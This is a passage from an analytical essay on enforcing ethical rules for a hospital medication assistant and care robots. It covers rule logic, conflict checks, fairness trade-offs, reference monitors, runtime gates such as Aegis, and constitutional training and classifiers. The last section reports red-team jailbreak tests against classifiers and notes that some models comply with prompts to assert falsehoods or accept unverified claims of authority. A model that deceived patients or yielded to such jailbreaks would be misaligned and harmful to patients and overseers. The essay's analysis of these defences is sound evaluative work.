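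In the standard example, a nursing-home robot opens the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked out what "unless" means in such a rule. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is not in Rome. It doesn't specify what happens if she is, because she might join remotely, so each "unless" clause needs an "in which case". They also treat each exception as an exception to the one before, so it applies only if all the earlier conditions are true.

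De Sanctis and colleagues use this nested reading for a robot that helps diabetes patients exercise. The table applies their exercise rule to two invented patients who have both stopped exercising because of knee pain. Maria has done six of ten repetitions, and the robot has already encouraged her. Jan has done all ten.

| Condition | Response | Maria | Jan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: the patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute | True | True |
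| Unless the patient did too few repetitions | Encourage the patient | True | False |
| Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on the screen how to continue | True | Not reached |
| Unless the exercises have caused physical problems | Suspend the session and alert a nurse | True | Not reached |
| Result | | The robot alerts a nurse | The robot shows the next exercise |

The robot gives Jan another exercise for his painful knee because he did everything it asked. De Sanctis and her co-authors chose the order deliberately, so that the robot would not interrupt a session when a patient merely lacked motivation. They want other parts of the robot's software to deal with severe physical problems. Four academics from computing-related fields reviewed the rules and generally found them correct, but a physiotherapist might have raised a case like Jan's.

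In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception with a true condition decides what the robot does, whether or not the earlier conditions are true. The robot would then alert a nurse for Jan as well. The same English sentence can therefore lead to different behavior, depending on how it is interpreted. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) recommend replacing "unless" with "if, then, else" to avoid such ambiguity. Their rewritten curtains rule gives the same decisions about the curtains but leaves out the robot's explanation to the user.

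For the medication assistant, R1 could become:

> When the assistant submits an order, pass it on only if every dose and the day's total are within the patient's limits. Otherwise, hold the order and tell the clinician.

The gate holds an order by default so that a gap in the records stops the order. In the logic programming languages that Troquard and colleagues use, a statement counts as false if the program cannot prove it. If the gate passed every order unless the dose was too high, a missing body weight could let an overdose through, because the gate could not prove that the dose was too high.

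The hospital also wants to let specialists authorise doses outside the limits. Under the nested reading, a further clause beginning "unless a specialist has authorised the dose" would apply only to orders already within the limits, which don't need an exception. The exception has to go inside the existing clause, so that the gate passes an order on if it is within the limits or a specialist has authorised that dose for that patient.

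### Rules that conflict

Rules that make sense individually can still conflict. Calinescu and colleagues give two rules for a home-care robot. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes unless the user refuses, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose a user falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The first rule now requires a call within two minutes, but the second forbids one for another three.

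Software can find such a conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which makes it possible to obey both rules. The team could also decide that a refusal after a fall does not apply to a fire, which seems closer to what the user meant. The software can't choose between these repairs, because the choice depends on how much weight the refusal should have.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, checked sets of rules for conflicts, redundancy, failure to prevent a known harm, and restrictions so strict that the system cannot do its job. In nine case studies, teams that included ethicists, lawyers and engineers found 62 problems in 233 rules, or roughly one for every four, so a hospital should expect to find some in its own rules. The check for missing protection works only for harms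 that somebody has listed. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, begin earlier, by writing down human values as goals next to the system's technical goals so that the people involved can negotiate conflicts at the design stage. They tried this on a network of medical body sensors.

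### Which requirements should become rules

Some requirements should never become rules for a gate. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a method for sorting them. A team first identifies the aim behind a standard or an internal policy, and then rewrites it as a control with seven parts. For R1, these could be:

- who acts: the assistant;
- the action: submitting an order;
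- what the action affects: the patient's medication;
- the condition: every single dose and the day's total are within the limits, or a specialist has authorised the dose;
- the decision: pass on or hold;
- the evidence: a log entry with the doses, the limits and the decision;
- the accountable owner: the chief pharmacist.

Koch then asks whether a machine can enforce the control while the system runs. Machine enforcement works well if the relevant facts are available before the action, the rule is exact, and applying it takes little social or ethical judgement. The case for it is stronger if the harm is hard to undo. The system should also be able to record clearly what it did.

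According to the answers, the team assigns the requirement to one or more of four layers: governance (which sets aims, thresholds and owners), design, runtime, and assurance (audits and monitoring). Ambiguous or high-impact cases go to a person.

In Koch's example, a company uses an AI agent for purchasing. A rule that only approved suppliers may receive orders suits the runtime layer, since the agent's software can look up the supplier before ordering. A rule that purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval also suits this layer. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly is too open-ended to check before each action, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions.

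The hospital's requirements divide in a similar way. Most of them need work in every column:

| | Rule for the gate | A person's judgement | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Hold any order above the limits | Whether a patient needs more than the usual maximum | Keep the limits current and name their owner |
| R2 | Show the notice before the assistant's first answer | Whether a confused patient has understood it | Repeat the user tests and set a pass mark |
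| R3 | Release no order without a clinician's approval | The treatment decision itself | Give clinicians enough time and information |
| R4 | At most, keep the assistant from using a patient's group where it has no medical relevance | Whether a difference in treatment has a medical reason | Choose a measure of fairness, compare groups regularly, and correct the assistant |

Koch's paper sets out a position and a method but reports no test on a working system, so nobody knows whether two teams would sort the same requirements the same way. Its warning about misplaced rules is still useful. If the hospital put R3 entirely in the first column, the gate would work perfectly, but clinicians could still approve orders without reading them.

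### Why R4 resists translation

Suppose the assistant also flags patients who need a follow-up appointment. The hospital has 100 patients in each group, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B need one. In both groups, the assistant flags 80 per cent of the patients who need follow-up and 10 per cent of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need follow-up | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
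| False flags | 5 | 8 |
| All flags | 45 | 24 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40 ÷ 45 = 89% | 16 ÷ 24 = 67% |

The assistant flags patients who need follow-up at the same rate in both groups, and its rate for patients who don't need it is also the same in both. It therefore treats the groups equally by one standard, but not by another, because a third of the flagged patients in group B come in unnecessarily, compared with a ninth in group A.

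The difference comes from the groups' different levels of need, not from prejudice in the assistant. If *p* is the share of patients who need follow-up, *t* the share of those patients the assistant flags, and *f* the share of other patients it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This depends on *p* even when *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. If the assistant flags any patients who need follow-up, it can meet both standards only if the groups have the same level of need or it never raises a false flag.

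The hospital could make flags equally reliable in both groups by being stricter in group B. If it reduced the false flags there from eight to two and still found 16 true cases, 16 of 18 flags would be correct, or 89 per cent. But a patient who needs no follow-up would then have a 10 per cent chance of a false flag in group A and a 2.5 per cent chance in group B, and patients in group A could complain. The hospital could instead flag the same number of patients in each group. To raise group B from 24 flags to 45, it would have to flag 21 more patients, of whom at most four need follow-up.

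Which kind of equality should count depends on the harm a mistake would do. If a missed case could be fatal and a false flag wastes an hour, the hospital has good reason to prioritize an equal chance of detection. If follow-up involves a painful test, false flags matter more. The hospital can use statistics to see the consequences of each choice, but the choice is a moral one. Once the hospital has chosen a measure, software can check it.

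Even then, the gate can't check R4 order by order, because all these shares describe groups. The audit also needs to know which patients needed follow-up, and the hospital may never learn this about patients the assistant didn't flag. With only 24 flags in group B, chance could move the 67 per cent by nearly 20 points either way, so the audit needs many more patients.

### What translation can get wrong

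Many seemingly technical choices in this work are moral ones. Assadi and Inverardi show how a robot could decide whether someone is "undressed". The user gives each kind of garment a score and sets a threshold, for example 0.8. With their example scores, a T-shirt at 0.4 and trousers at 0.5 together count as dressed, while trousers alone do not. Letting the user set the numbers is reasonable, but applying one person's numbers to everybody in a nursing home would impose that person's idea of modesty on them all.

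Priorities raise the same problem. Instead of writing exceptions, Drechsler and Plump rank principles and let software compare actions. If an attacker asks where someone is, the software ranks lying above telling the truth, because truthfulness has priority 50 and protecting life has priority 100. But in their example, non-discrimination is a hard constraint that overrides every ranked principle, including the protection of life. If the only way to save a patient's life involved a discriminatory criterion, the software would rank an action that endangered the patient higher. They offer the ranking only as an illustration, but a hospital that copied it would adopt this moral position through one entry in a table.

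Experts can also disagree about what a rule protects. When the four academics reviewed the exercise robot's other rules, two thought that withholding a patient's data unless the patient consented protected autonomy. A third thought it was only a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues followed that view. This disagreement changed only the rule's label, but a similar one about R4 in the hospital would change which patients get appointments.

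The other danger is that a rule leaves out context. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that it is very hard to write requirements that capture what seems obviously reasonable to people in a situation. A cancer patient who has taken morphine for months may need a dose that would kill someone else. A pharmacist would see this from the patient's history, but a gate that compares the order with a standard dose table would block it and leave the patient in pain.

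Supporters of translating ethical requirements into rules can respond that rules can include exceptions, be revised and refer cases to people. An exception for patients with a tolerance to morphine would solve this case. But exceptions help only in situations that someone foresaw, and each new one can interact with the others, as happened with Jan's knee.

Revising the rule can fix some problems that nobody foresaw. The hospital could review held orders every month and change the rule when it finds false blocks. Missed violations are harder to find because they don't appear among the held orders, so the review would also need incident reports and a sample of the orders that passed. Revision may still fail to produce workable rules, and Calinescu and colleagues treat stopping the project as a valid outcome if a team can't find a stable combination of rules and capabilities.

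Referral works best when the software can detect that it has no answer. Drechsler and Plump's program reports a tie when two actions violate the same number of principles at every level of priority, and a person can then decide. But the software can't refer a case that it wrongly classifies as clear. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision can be inappropriate if the system has misdescribed the situation. For example, a gate with the wrong body weight on file may approve an overdose for a child without referring the case to a person.

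These replies don't remove the contested choices, but neither does doing without a written rule. A clinician on the night shift still has to decide whether a dose is too high or which of two patients needs the appointment more, and her colleague may decide differently the next morning without either of them recording why. A written rule at least gives patients and staff something definite to dispute, if someone with the authority to change it will listen. If the hospital states that R4 means an equal chance of detection, a patient in group B who has come in twice for nothing can find out why and argue for a different measure.

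## Blocking forbidden actions while the system runs

Once the pharmacists have settled the exact rule for R1, engineers can build the gate that applies it. The assistant submits each order as structured data, with separate fields for the patient, the drug, the dose and the unit. At this point nothing has reached the pharmacy. The gate looks up the facts that the rule needs and compares the order with the limits. It then does one of four things:

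- It permits the order and passes it on unchanged.
- It alters the order, for example by lowering the dose to the maximum.
- It blocks the order.
- It refers the order to a person and holds it until that person decides.

Altering works well for R2, because a gate can add a missing notice to a message and leave the rest alone, but it is a poor choice for R1. If the assistant orders ten times the permitted dose, it may have confused two drugs or two patients, and a gate that cut the dose to the maximum would make an obvious error look like a normal order. Blocking an order without telling anyone is also dangerous, because the patient goes without the medicine. Under the hospital's rule, the gate therefore refers excessive orders to a clinician. She reviews a few orders instead of all of them, but like any human overseer, she still needs enough time and information to review them properly.

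### Three conditions for a reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out what such a component needs long before language models existed. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a file or another resource. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It is always invoked, so no action takes place without a check.
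2. It is protected from tampering, so the programs under its control cannot change it.
3. It is small enough to verify, so people can analyse and test all of it.

The first condition depends on everything around the gate, so the hospital can't meet it by building a better gate. Engineers have to set up the pharmacy's system to accept the assistant's orders only from the gate, and check this again whenever someone adds a connection. The protection against tampering should cover the table of maximum doses and the patient data as well as the gate's code, since a change to any of them changes what the gate permits.

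The requirement that the component be small is a good reason not to use a language model in the gate for R1. Comparing a dose with a limit takes a few lines of code, which a pharmacist and an engineer can read together in an afternoon, whereas nobody can read through the billions of numbers in a language model. Some requirements are too vague to write as a few lines of code. For these, developers use filters that learn from examples, which people can't read through in the same way.

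### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that the rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run and stopping it are those computer scientists call safety properties, which have the form "this never happens". The term is not specific to patient safety. Two examples are "the assistant never issues an order above the maximum" and "the assistant never answers a patient before showing the notice".

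Basin (2012) summarises the result in two conditions. First, the sequence of the system's actions must be enough to show whether the system complies. Second, a run that complies in the end must not have contained a violation at any earlier stage, so no later action can make up for an earlier breach. This is because a monitor only ever observes the beginning of a run. It can stop the system if that beginning already breaks the rule or if the next action would break it.

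A monitor cannot enforce a promise that something good will eventually happen by stopping the system. If the promise is "every patient who asks for pain relief eventually gets a decision", the decision could still come however long a patient has waited, so there is never a point at which the system has definitely broken the promise. If the monitor stopped the system, the patients still waiting would never get a decision.

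A deadline doesn't solve this. If the requirement is a decision within ten minutes, it has definitely been broken once ten minutes pass without one, but the gate can't stop time from passing. A monitor that can also start actions does better. It could call a second clinician after five minutes, which makes a timely decision more likely, though the second clinician may be busy too.

R4 falls outside Schneider's class for another reason. Suppose the hospital requires that a patient's ethnic group make no difference to the assistant's answer. To find a breach, someone has to compare two runs that differ only in ethnic group, because either run may look fine by itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time can't detect such a breach, so R4 needs audits.

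Schneider's result also shows that a record of "zero violations" can mean little. A gate that blocks every order satisfies R1, because a system that never acts does nothing forbidden. Anyone who reports that a gate let nothing bad through should therefore also report how many good orders it stopped.

### Rice's theorem and declared actions

Engineers could try to prevent overdoses earlier, by analysing the assistant's program to work out whether it would ever order one. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that this cannot work in general and that developers should build AI systems differently. He lists the company Mashin as his affiliation.

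One of the two boundaries in McCann's title encloses everything a system can do, and the other encloses everything its rules cover. Where they overlap, the rules govern real actions. Actions without a rule are a risk. He calls rules about things the system can't do "theater", such as a hospital policy on how an assistant should prescribe opioids when it has no permission to order them. McCann thinks that adding more filters and audits enlarges both the useful and the useless parts of the rules, and that the two boundaries never quite match.

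His main argument rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has the property. The overdose case shows why:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it would ever order an overdose.
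2. Take any calculation that orders nothing itself, and write a program that first runs this calculation and then orders an overdose.
3. This program orders an overdose if, and only if, the calculation finishes.
4. So the checker could determine, for every calculation, whether it ever finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. So the checker cannot exist.

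McCann proposes checking actions instead of analysing programs. The program may run any computation, but it can only produce a description of the action it is meant to take. A separate component checks the description and then carries out the action or refuses. Software can always check whether the number in the dose field exceeds 90, however complicated the program that produced the number. McCann calls the governance "coterminous" if every action the system can take passes through such a component and programmers can still write any program they need, because what the system can do and what is governed then have the same boundary. He points out that databases and operating systems have long worked in a similar way.

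This is good advice, but Rice's theorem supports it less than McCann suggests. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that rejects every program it can't prove compliant. Such a checker would miss no violations, but it would also block some compliant programs. McCann accepts that the theorem no longer applies if programmers use a language restricted enough to analyse, though this limits what they can write.

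The theorem also has little bearing on ordinary runtime gates. A gate doesn't have to predict a program's next action, because it can wait until the program proposes one. Anderson's reference monitor already worked this way. McCann extends the limit to monitors because he thinks they cannot always tell in advance that a program is about to break a rule. He concedes that chatbot filters judge one answer at a time and fail because nobody has an exact definition of "harmful", so undecidability isn't what makes filtering hard.

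He also compares a monitor to a pharmacist who catches 99 per cent of excessive doses and so will probably miss at least one in 100. Similarly, if a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways a system can act, at least one of 100 actions will probably escape it. This assumes that each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of being uncovered, but real systems use some functions constantly and others never. An assistant that only submits orders through the gate is still covered after a million orders. The calculation fairly illustrates why a reference monitor must always be invoked, but it doesn't estimate the risk for any particular system.

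Declared actions are easy to check because the question is narrow, such as whether a dose is at most 90 milligrams. Such a check doesn't make it any easier to tell whether the order will harm the patient. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes a gate inside the language model's text generation that stops the model from producing any word that would take an order outside a permitted grammar. He acknowledges that if a harmful order has the permitted form, the system will carry it out and record it as compliant. A program that explored 324 distinct states of a simplified model of his design found no forbidden action, but the delay of less than a millisecond is a target he has yet to test.

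McCann concedes the same point in general terms, writing that a system built his way will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. He timed his own implementation over 50 repetitions and found a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. So the checks take almost no time, at least for simple actions, but the test didn't measure how many harmful actions they would stop. Because the 454 computer-checked theorems in a companion paper concern the system's structure, they can't show that a dose table is right.

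For a buyer, his most important concession is that most existing agent systems would need rebuilding, because their programs can act directly on the outside world. He thinks nobody can add this kind of governance afterwards. That seems too strong for R1, because the hospital controls the pharmacy's system and can make it reject any order that has not come through the gate, however the assistant is built. But this secures only orders. If the assistant can also send messages or change appointments, the hospital would need a gate for each of those actions, and it should ask the supplier for a complete list of what the assistant can do before signing the contract.

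### Three proposals and their evidence

Several researchers have proposed complete systems for enforcing ethical rules at runtime. Three of them show how far apart design and evidence can be.

| | SLEEC@run.time | Ethical Firewall | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Assistive robot | AI in medicine and education | Agents based on language models |
| When the check happens | Whenever a relevant condition changes | Before each decision takes effect | Before each output leaves the system |
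| Response to a problem | The robot gets a new task | Correction or referral to a person | Refusal or shutdown |
| What exists | Working software, with code and data online | A concept on paper | Working software, by its developer's account, with closed code |
| Who tested it | Its designers | Nobody | Its designer, who owns rights in it |

**SLEEC@run.time.** De Sanctis and colleagues wrap a control loop around a robot, here the one that helps diabetes patients exercise. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a room at 26 degrees or more counts as "too warm". An enforcer applies the "unless" rules to these conditions to determine what the robot must do. An executor turns the result into tasks, which replace those the robot had planned. Staff can load new rules while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software.

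Unlike the pharmacy gate, this loop responds to a situation that has already arisen and steers the robot back to acceptable behaviour. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that the robot will sometimes enter what they call an ethics-critical state, as long as some sequence of actions leads out of it. That is reasonable for a patient who has stopped exercising, but not for an overdose, which the assistant can't take back. The loop also depends on the robot to carry out its new task. If the robot fails to, or if the rules don't cover the situation, the system can end up in a state that the loop can't get it out of.

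The researchers generated 750 test cases by giving random values to the conditions in their nine rules. A small wheeled robot stood in for the assistive robot, and software simulated what it would sense and do. In all 750 cases the enforcer chose the task that the rules prescribe, which makes a failure rate above 0.4 per cent unlikely, at least for situations generated in the same way. Enforcement added an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104, too short for anyone exercising with a robot to notice.

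They also tested much larger sets of invented rules, with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. A rule set about as large as the biggest one from earlier research in their comparison took 15 milliseconds to evaluate. Speed is therefore no obstacle for rule sets of the size people have written so far.

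The tests by De Sanctis and colleagues support the claim that their software does what its nine rules prescribe, but not their broader conclusion that it "effectively ensures" adherence to ethical principles. The expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the tests could not reveal a mistake in a rule. Jan, the invented patient whose knee hurts after ten repetitions, would get another exercise, and the test would mark this as correct. The team demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, and the prototype did not yet implement time limits such as that rule's one-minute rest.

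*Provable AI Ethics and Explainability in Medical and Educational AI Agents*, by Andrej Thurzo, proposes an "Ethical Firewall" in which every decision by the AI would come with a formal proof that it satisfies the system's ethical rules. The system would store each proof on a distributed ledger, a record kept in many copies so that nobody can quietly change it. It would also constantly estimate the risk of harm and call in a person when the risk became too high. Thurzo compares this to the way fear makes people cautious.

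In one of Thurzo's examples, the system proves before each treatment recommendation that the dose is within the safe maximum. This is feasible because it is the same comparison of two numbers that the pharmacy gate makes. But the system could not prove that a prescription meets his more general rule, that an action must not lead to harm at any future point, because nearly every medicine can have side effects. Thurzo also wants the system to alert a clinician if a treatment plan shows even a marginal risk of harm. Applied literally, this would return nearly all of the hospital's 10,000 monthly recommendations to review by clinicians.

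Thurzo introduces the firewall as a way to make ethical compliance "as irrefutable as arithmetic", but he did not build or test it. The journal published the reviews of his paper. One reviewer called the rationale weak, and another asked for clearer results, perhaps with data. A third objected that the paper had no case study or review of existing frameworks, and that the approach remained "very high level ignoring implementation challenges".

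Thurzo's revisions satisfied the first and third reviewers, but the third asked him to tone down a sentence that promised an irrefutable proof for every decision. Thurzo kept the promise in the published version but added that it depends on solving problems of scale, conflicts between values and the limits of formal verification. Those are most of the problems an engineer would have to solve to build the system. The paper is useful as a list of the system's parts and their weaknesses. Thurzo includes among the weaknesses the danger that people will stop asking questions once they see a proof.

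*Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes Aegis, a system similar to the firewall, and reports measurements. When an agent first starts, Aegis ties it to a sealed policy. The seal is a hash, a short code computed from the policy's text. If anyone alters a single character of the text, the hash changes. Before any output leaves the system, one component checks it against the policy, and another releases it only with a cryptographic proof of compliance. The system shuts down if the policy no longer matches its seal. Only a vote by several validators can legitimately change the policy.

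Mazzocchetti altered the hash 100 times while the system was running. Verification took a median of 238 milliseconds, after which the system shut down. In normal operation, the proofs delayed each output by about 9 milliseconds. He then compared the agent with an ungoverned one on the same tasks, in five runs:

| | With Aegis | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which published behaviour stayed within the policy | 98.2% | 65.7% |
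| Episodes in which the system blocked an output | 12.3% | 0% |

The difference is large, but the published results still show the system acting outside the policy in 1.8 per cent of episodes. Mazzocchetti asks whether the system can act outside the rules it started with and answers "always No", but he doesn't explain these violations. Perhaps the checks missed them, or perhaps he scored the results by a stricter standard than the one the system enforced. A hospital using the system to enforce a dose limit would need to know which explanation is correct.

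The comparison also overstates the effect of Aegis. The ungoverned agent broke the policy in 34.3 per cent of episodes. If each episode involved one proposed output, the governed agent proposed a forbidden one in at most 14.1 per cent (12.3 per cent blocked plus 1.8 per cent that got through), less than half as often. Blocking can therefore explain at most 12.3 of the 32.5 percentage points between the two. The rest must come from other differences between the agents, and Mazzocchetti describes the ungoverned one as a simple agent without memory. A fairer test would run the same agent with and without the gate. He also doesn't report how many of the blocked outputs were harmless.

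His description also leaves open what happens when an output fails the check. In his outline of the program, the system shuts down, but in his account of the trials, it can also just refuse the output. At a block rate of 12.3 per cent, shutting down each time would stop a hospital's assistant after about every eighth order, and other patients would wait for their medicines until someone restarted it.

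Mazzocchetti founded SPQR Technologies, which makes Aegis, and owns rights in the system. He has not released the full source code. He acknowledges that his trials show feasibility under controlled conditions and that outside replication would strengthen the case. No one else has repeated the trials yet, so the timings are plausible but unconfirmed, and the 98.2 per cent is the developer's own figure.

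### A correct check on a wrong weight

In all three designs, the gate can apply the wrong limit if the data it relies on is wrong, and better engineering of the gate can't fix this. Suppose the maximum for a painkiller is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A baby who weighs 6 kilograms may have 15 × 6 = 90 milligrams. But if a nurse mistakenly types 60 kilograms into the record, the gate calculates a limit of 15 × 60 = 900 milligrams. The table shows what happens to an order for 600 milligrams, depending on the patient's real weight and the weight on record.

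| Real weight | Weight on record | Correct limit | Limit the gate applies | Result for 600 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg | 6 kg | 90 mg | 90 mg | Held, correctly |
| 6 kg | 60 kg | 90 mg | 900 mg | Passed: a missed violation |
| 60 kg | 6 kg | 900 mg | 90 mg | Held: a false block |
| 60 kg | 60 kg | 900 mg | 900 mg | Passed, correctly |

In the second row, the baby gets more than six times the permitted dose even though the gate worked as its engineers intended. They could even have proved that it never passes an order above 15 times the recorded weight. But R1 is about the child's actual weight, so the proof establishes R1 only if the record never overstates that weight, and no analysis of the gate's code can establish that.

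Sealing records and proving compliance don't help here. A ledger like Thurzo's would permanently preserve the wrong weight. Aegis could produce a valid proof that an order for 600 milligrams complied with the policy. Such proofs are meant to reveal nothing about the data behind them, so an auditor who saw only the proof couldn't notice the 60 kilograms. The assistant probably wouldn't notice either. If it calculated the dose from the same record, its order would agree with the gate's limit because both were based on the wrong weight.

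The hospital can reduce the danger by having the gate hold any order for which the recorded weight is implausible at the patient's age. If the gate accepted only 4 to 10 kilograms at four months, it would catch the 60-kilogram entry, but it would miss a 9 typed in place of the 6. That error raises the limit to 135 milligrams, 50 percent more than the child should have. To catch small errors like this, someone has to weigh the baby again.

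The robot experiments by Dennis and colleagues show the same gap between what is proved and what happens in the world, even though every part of the ethical software worked. Their governor ranks a robot's possible actions by predicted harm. To verify the governor on its own, they gave it four abstract actions, each with any mixture of four bad outcomes, and a model checker went through all 65,536 combinations. They proved that the governor selects an action predicted to result in a human falling only if every other action has the same prediction. This confirms that it ranks the outcomes as they intended, provided the predictions are right.

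In their simulation with the hole and two humans on a five-by-five grid, the first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot always began by moving to the far corner because that was the safe square closest to its goal. It couldn't detect that a human was in danger until the human had moved, and by then the hole lay between the robot and the second human.

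The proofs about the governor were correct, but the ordinary part of the software that chose the route caused the problem. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares. They add that the governor simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move now will leave only bad moves later. The 72 per cent figure comes from a crude grid and can't be used to predict how real robots would perform. The result does show that completely verifying a machine's ethical component doesn't remove the need to test the whole machine in its surroundings.

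The hospital can run such a test before the gate blocks anything. For a month, the gate would check every order and record its decision while the staff worked as before. Suppose it would have held 150 of 10,000 orders, and the pharmacists find that 60 of these were excessive and 90 had a good medical reason. The hospital could then expect about 90 false blocks a month.

To estimate the missed violations, the pharmacists could check a random 500 of the 9,850 orders that the gate would have passed. If they found one overdose, the best estimate for the whole month would be about 20, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 110. A nurse would also have to reweigh each patient in the sample, because a pharmacist who relied on the recorded 60 kilograms would agree with the gate.

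## Training and filtering models to follow rules

The pharmacy gate checks orders, but the assistant also talks to patients. Suppose a patient writes that her back still hurts at night, and the assistant replies, "Two more tablets before bed won't do any harm." No order reaches the pharmacy, so the gate has nothing to check, yet the assistant has made a treatment decision that R3 reserves for a clinician. The hospital therefore adds a rule that the assistant's messages must not advise a patient to start, stop or change a medicine unless a clinician has made that decision.

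This rule depends on what a message means, so engineers can't check it by comparing two numbers. A search for "two more tablets" would also block "Don't take two more tablets" and "Dr Novak wants you to take two more tablets", and it would miss "You could double up tonight". For rules like this, developers can write instructions to the model, train it on stated principles, or add a classifier, a separate program that sorts messages into permitted and forbidden.

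### Instructions and training

A language model generates each word from all the text before it, and developers train it to follow instructions in that text. The hospital can therefore put the advice rule in the system prompt in an afternoon and reword it the next day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in single exchanges and in longer conversations. Anthropic found the same for Claude Opus 5. An earlier model, Fable 5, had become worse at conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic writes that changes to the system prompt largely fixed the problem.

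But nothing forces the model to always prioritize the instruction over the patient's messages, which are part of the same text. Following instructions can also be a weakness. Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert minor falsehoods. If a supplier wrote "introduce yourself as Nurse Anna", the model might comply, which would breach R2.

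Constitutional training aims to build the principles into the model itself. Developers write them in a document, called a constitution, and use it to produce training examples. In the method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, the model drafted an answer, criticised it against a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same kind of principle, and its preferences served as the reward in further training. Under the advice rule, the model might rewrite "take two more tablets" as "I can't change your dose, but I can ask the ward to call you". After training on enough such examples, the model usually gives the second answer without the rewriting step.

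Training makes good answers more likely, but it doesn't put a rule in the model that an engineer could inspect. Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu, who all list the company Preamble as an affiliation, cite the criticism that training on pairs of instructions and desired answers teaches surface patterns rather than the task (*AI Ethics by Design*, 2024). In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 per cent of test requests that broke its policies, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. Opus 4.1 still responded harmfully to about one in 80 of these requests.

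Newer models aren't always better either. A year later, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authority that it couldn't verify, which would matter if a patient's son told the assistant he was a doctor. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

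### Classifiers that screen messages

A classifier checks messages independently of the model's own behaviour. For Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, developers write a second kind of constitution, which describes permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For example, it allows help with college chemistry but not with making certain dangerous chemicals. A language model generates examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and the developers train the classifier on them. The classifier then scores each message, and the software blocks any message that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more permitted messages.

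*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents the first generation of these classifiers, one for what users write and another for the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that scores each answer together with the question. First, a probe uses a simple formula to calculate a score from numbers the model has already computed while generating the answer, which takes almost no extra compute. If that score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the software combines the two scores. Both generations screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table includes some figures from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

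| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Test for missed violations | Automated attacks | About 198,000 attempts by people, over some 1,700 hours |
| Result | 4.4% of attacks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | One serious weakness, and no single strategy that worked on all eight test questions |
| Test for false blocks | 5,000 real conversations | One month of real traffic, which the system scored without blocking anything |
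| Result | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | The system flagged 0.05% of queries |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

These are good results, but the single weakness found in 198,000 attempts doesn't measure how often the new design missed violations. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness only if one strategy got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions, so an attempt that extracted one dangerous answer didn't count. The improvement could also be partly luck. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, they would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

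Anthropic describes the change in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic. The drop from that figure is about a third, and two of their intermediate designs refused even less than the final one. The 0.05 per cent includes any queries the system was right to refuse, so the share of false blocks may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, though they presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference.

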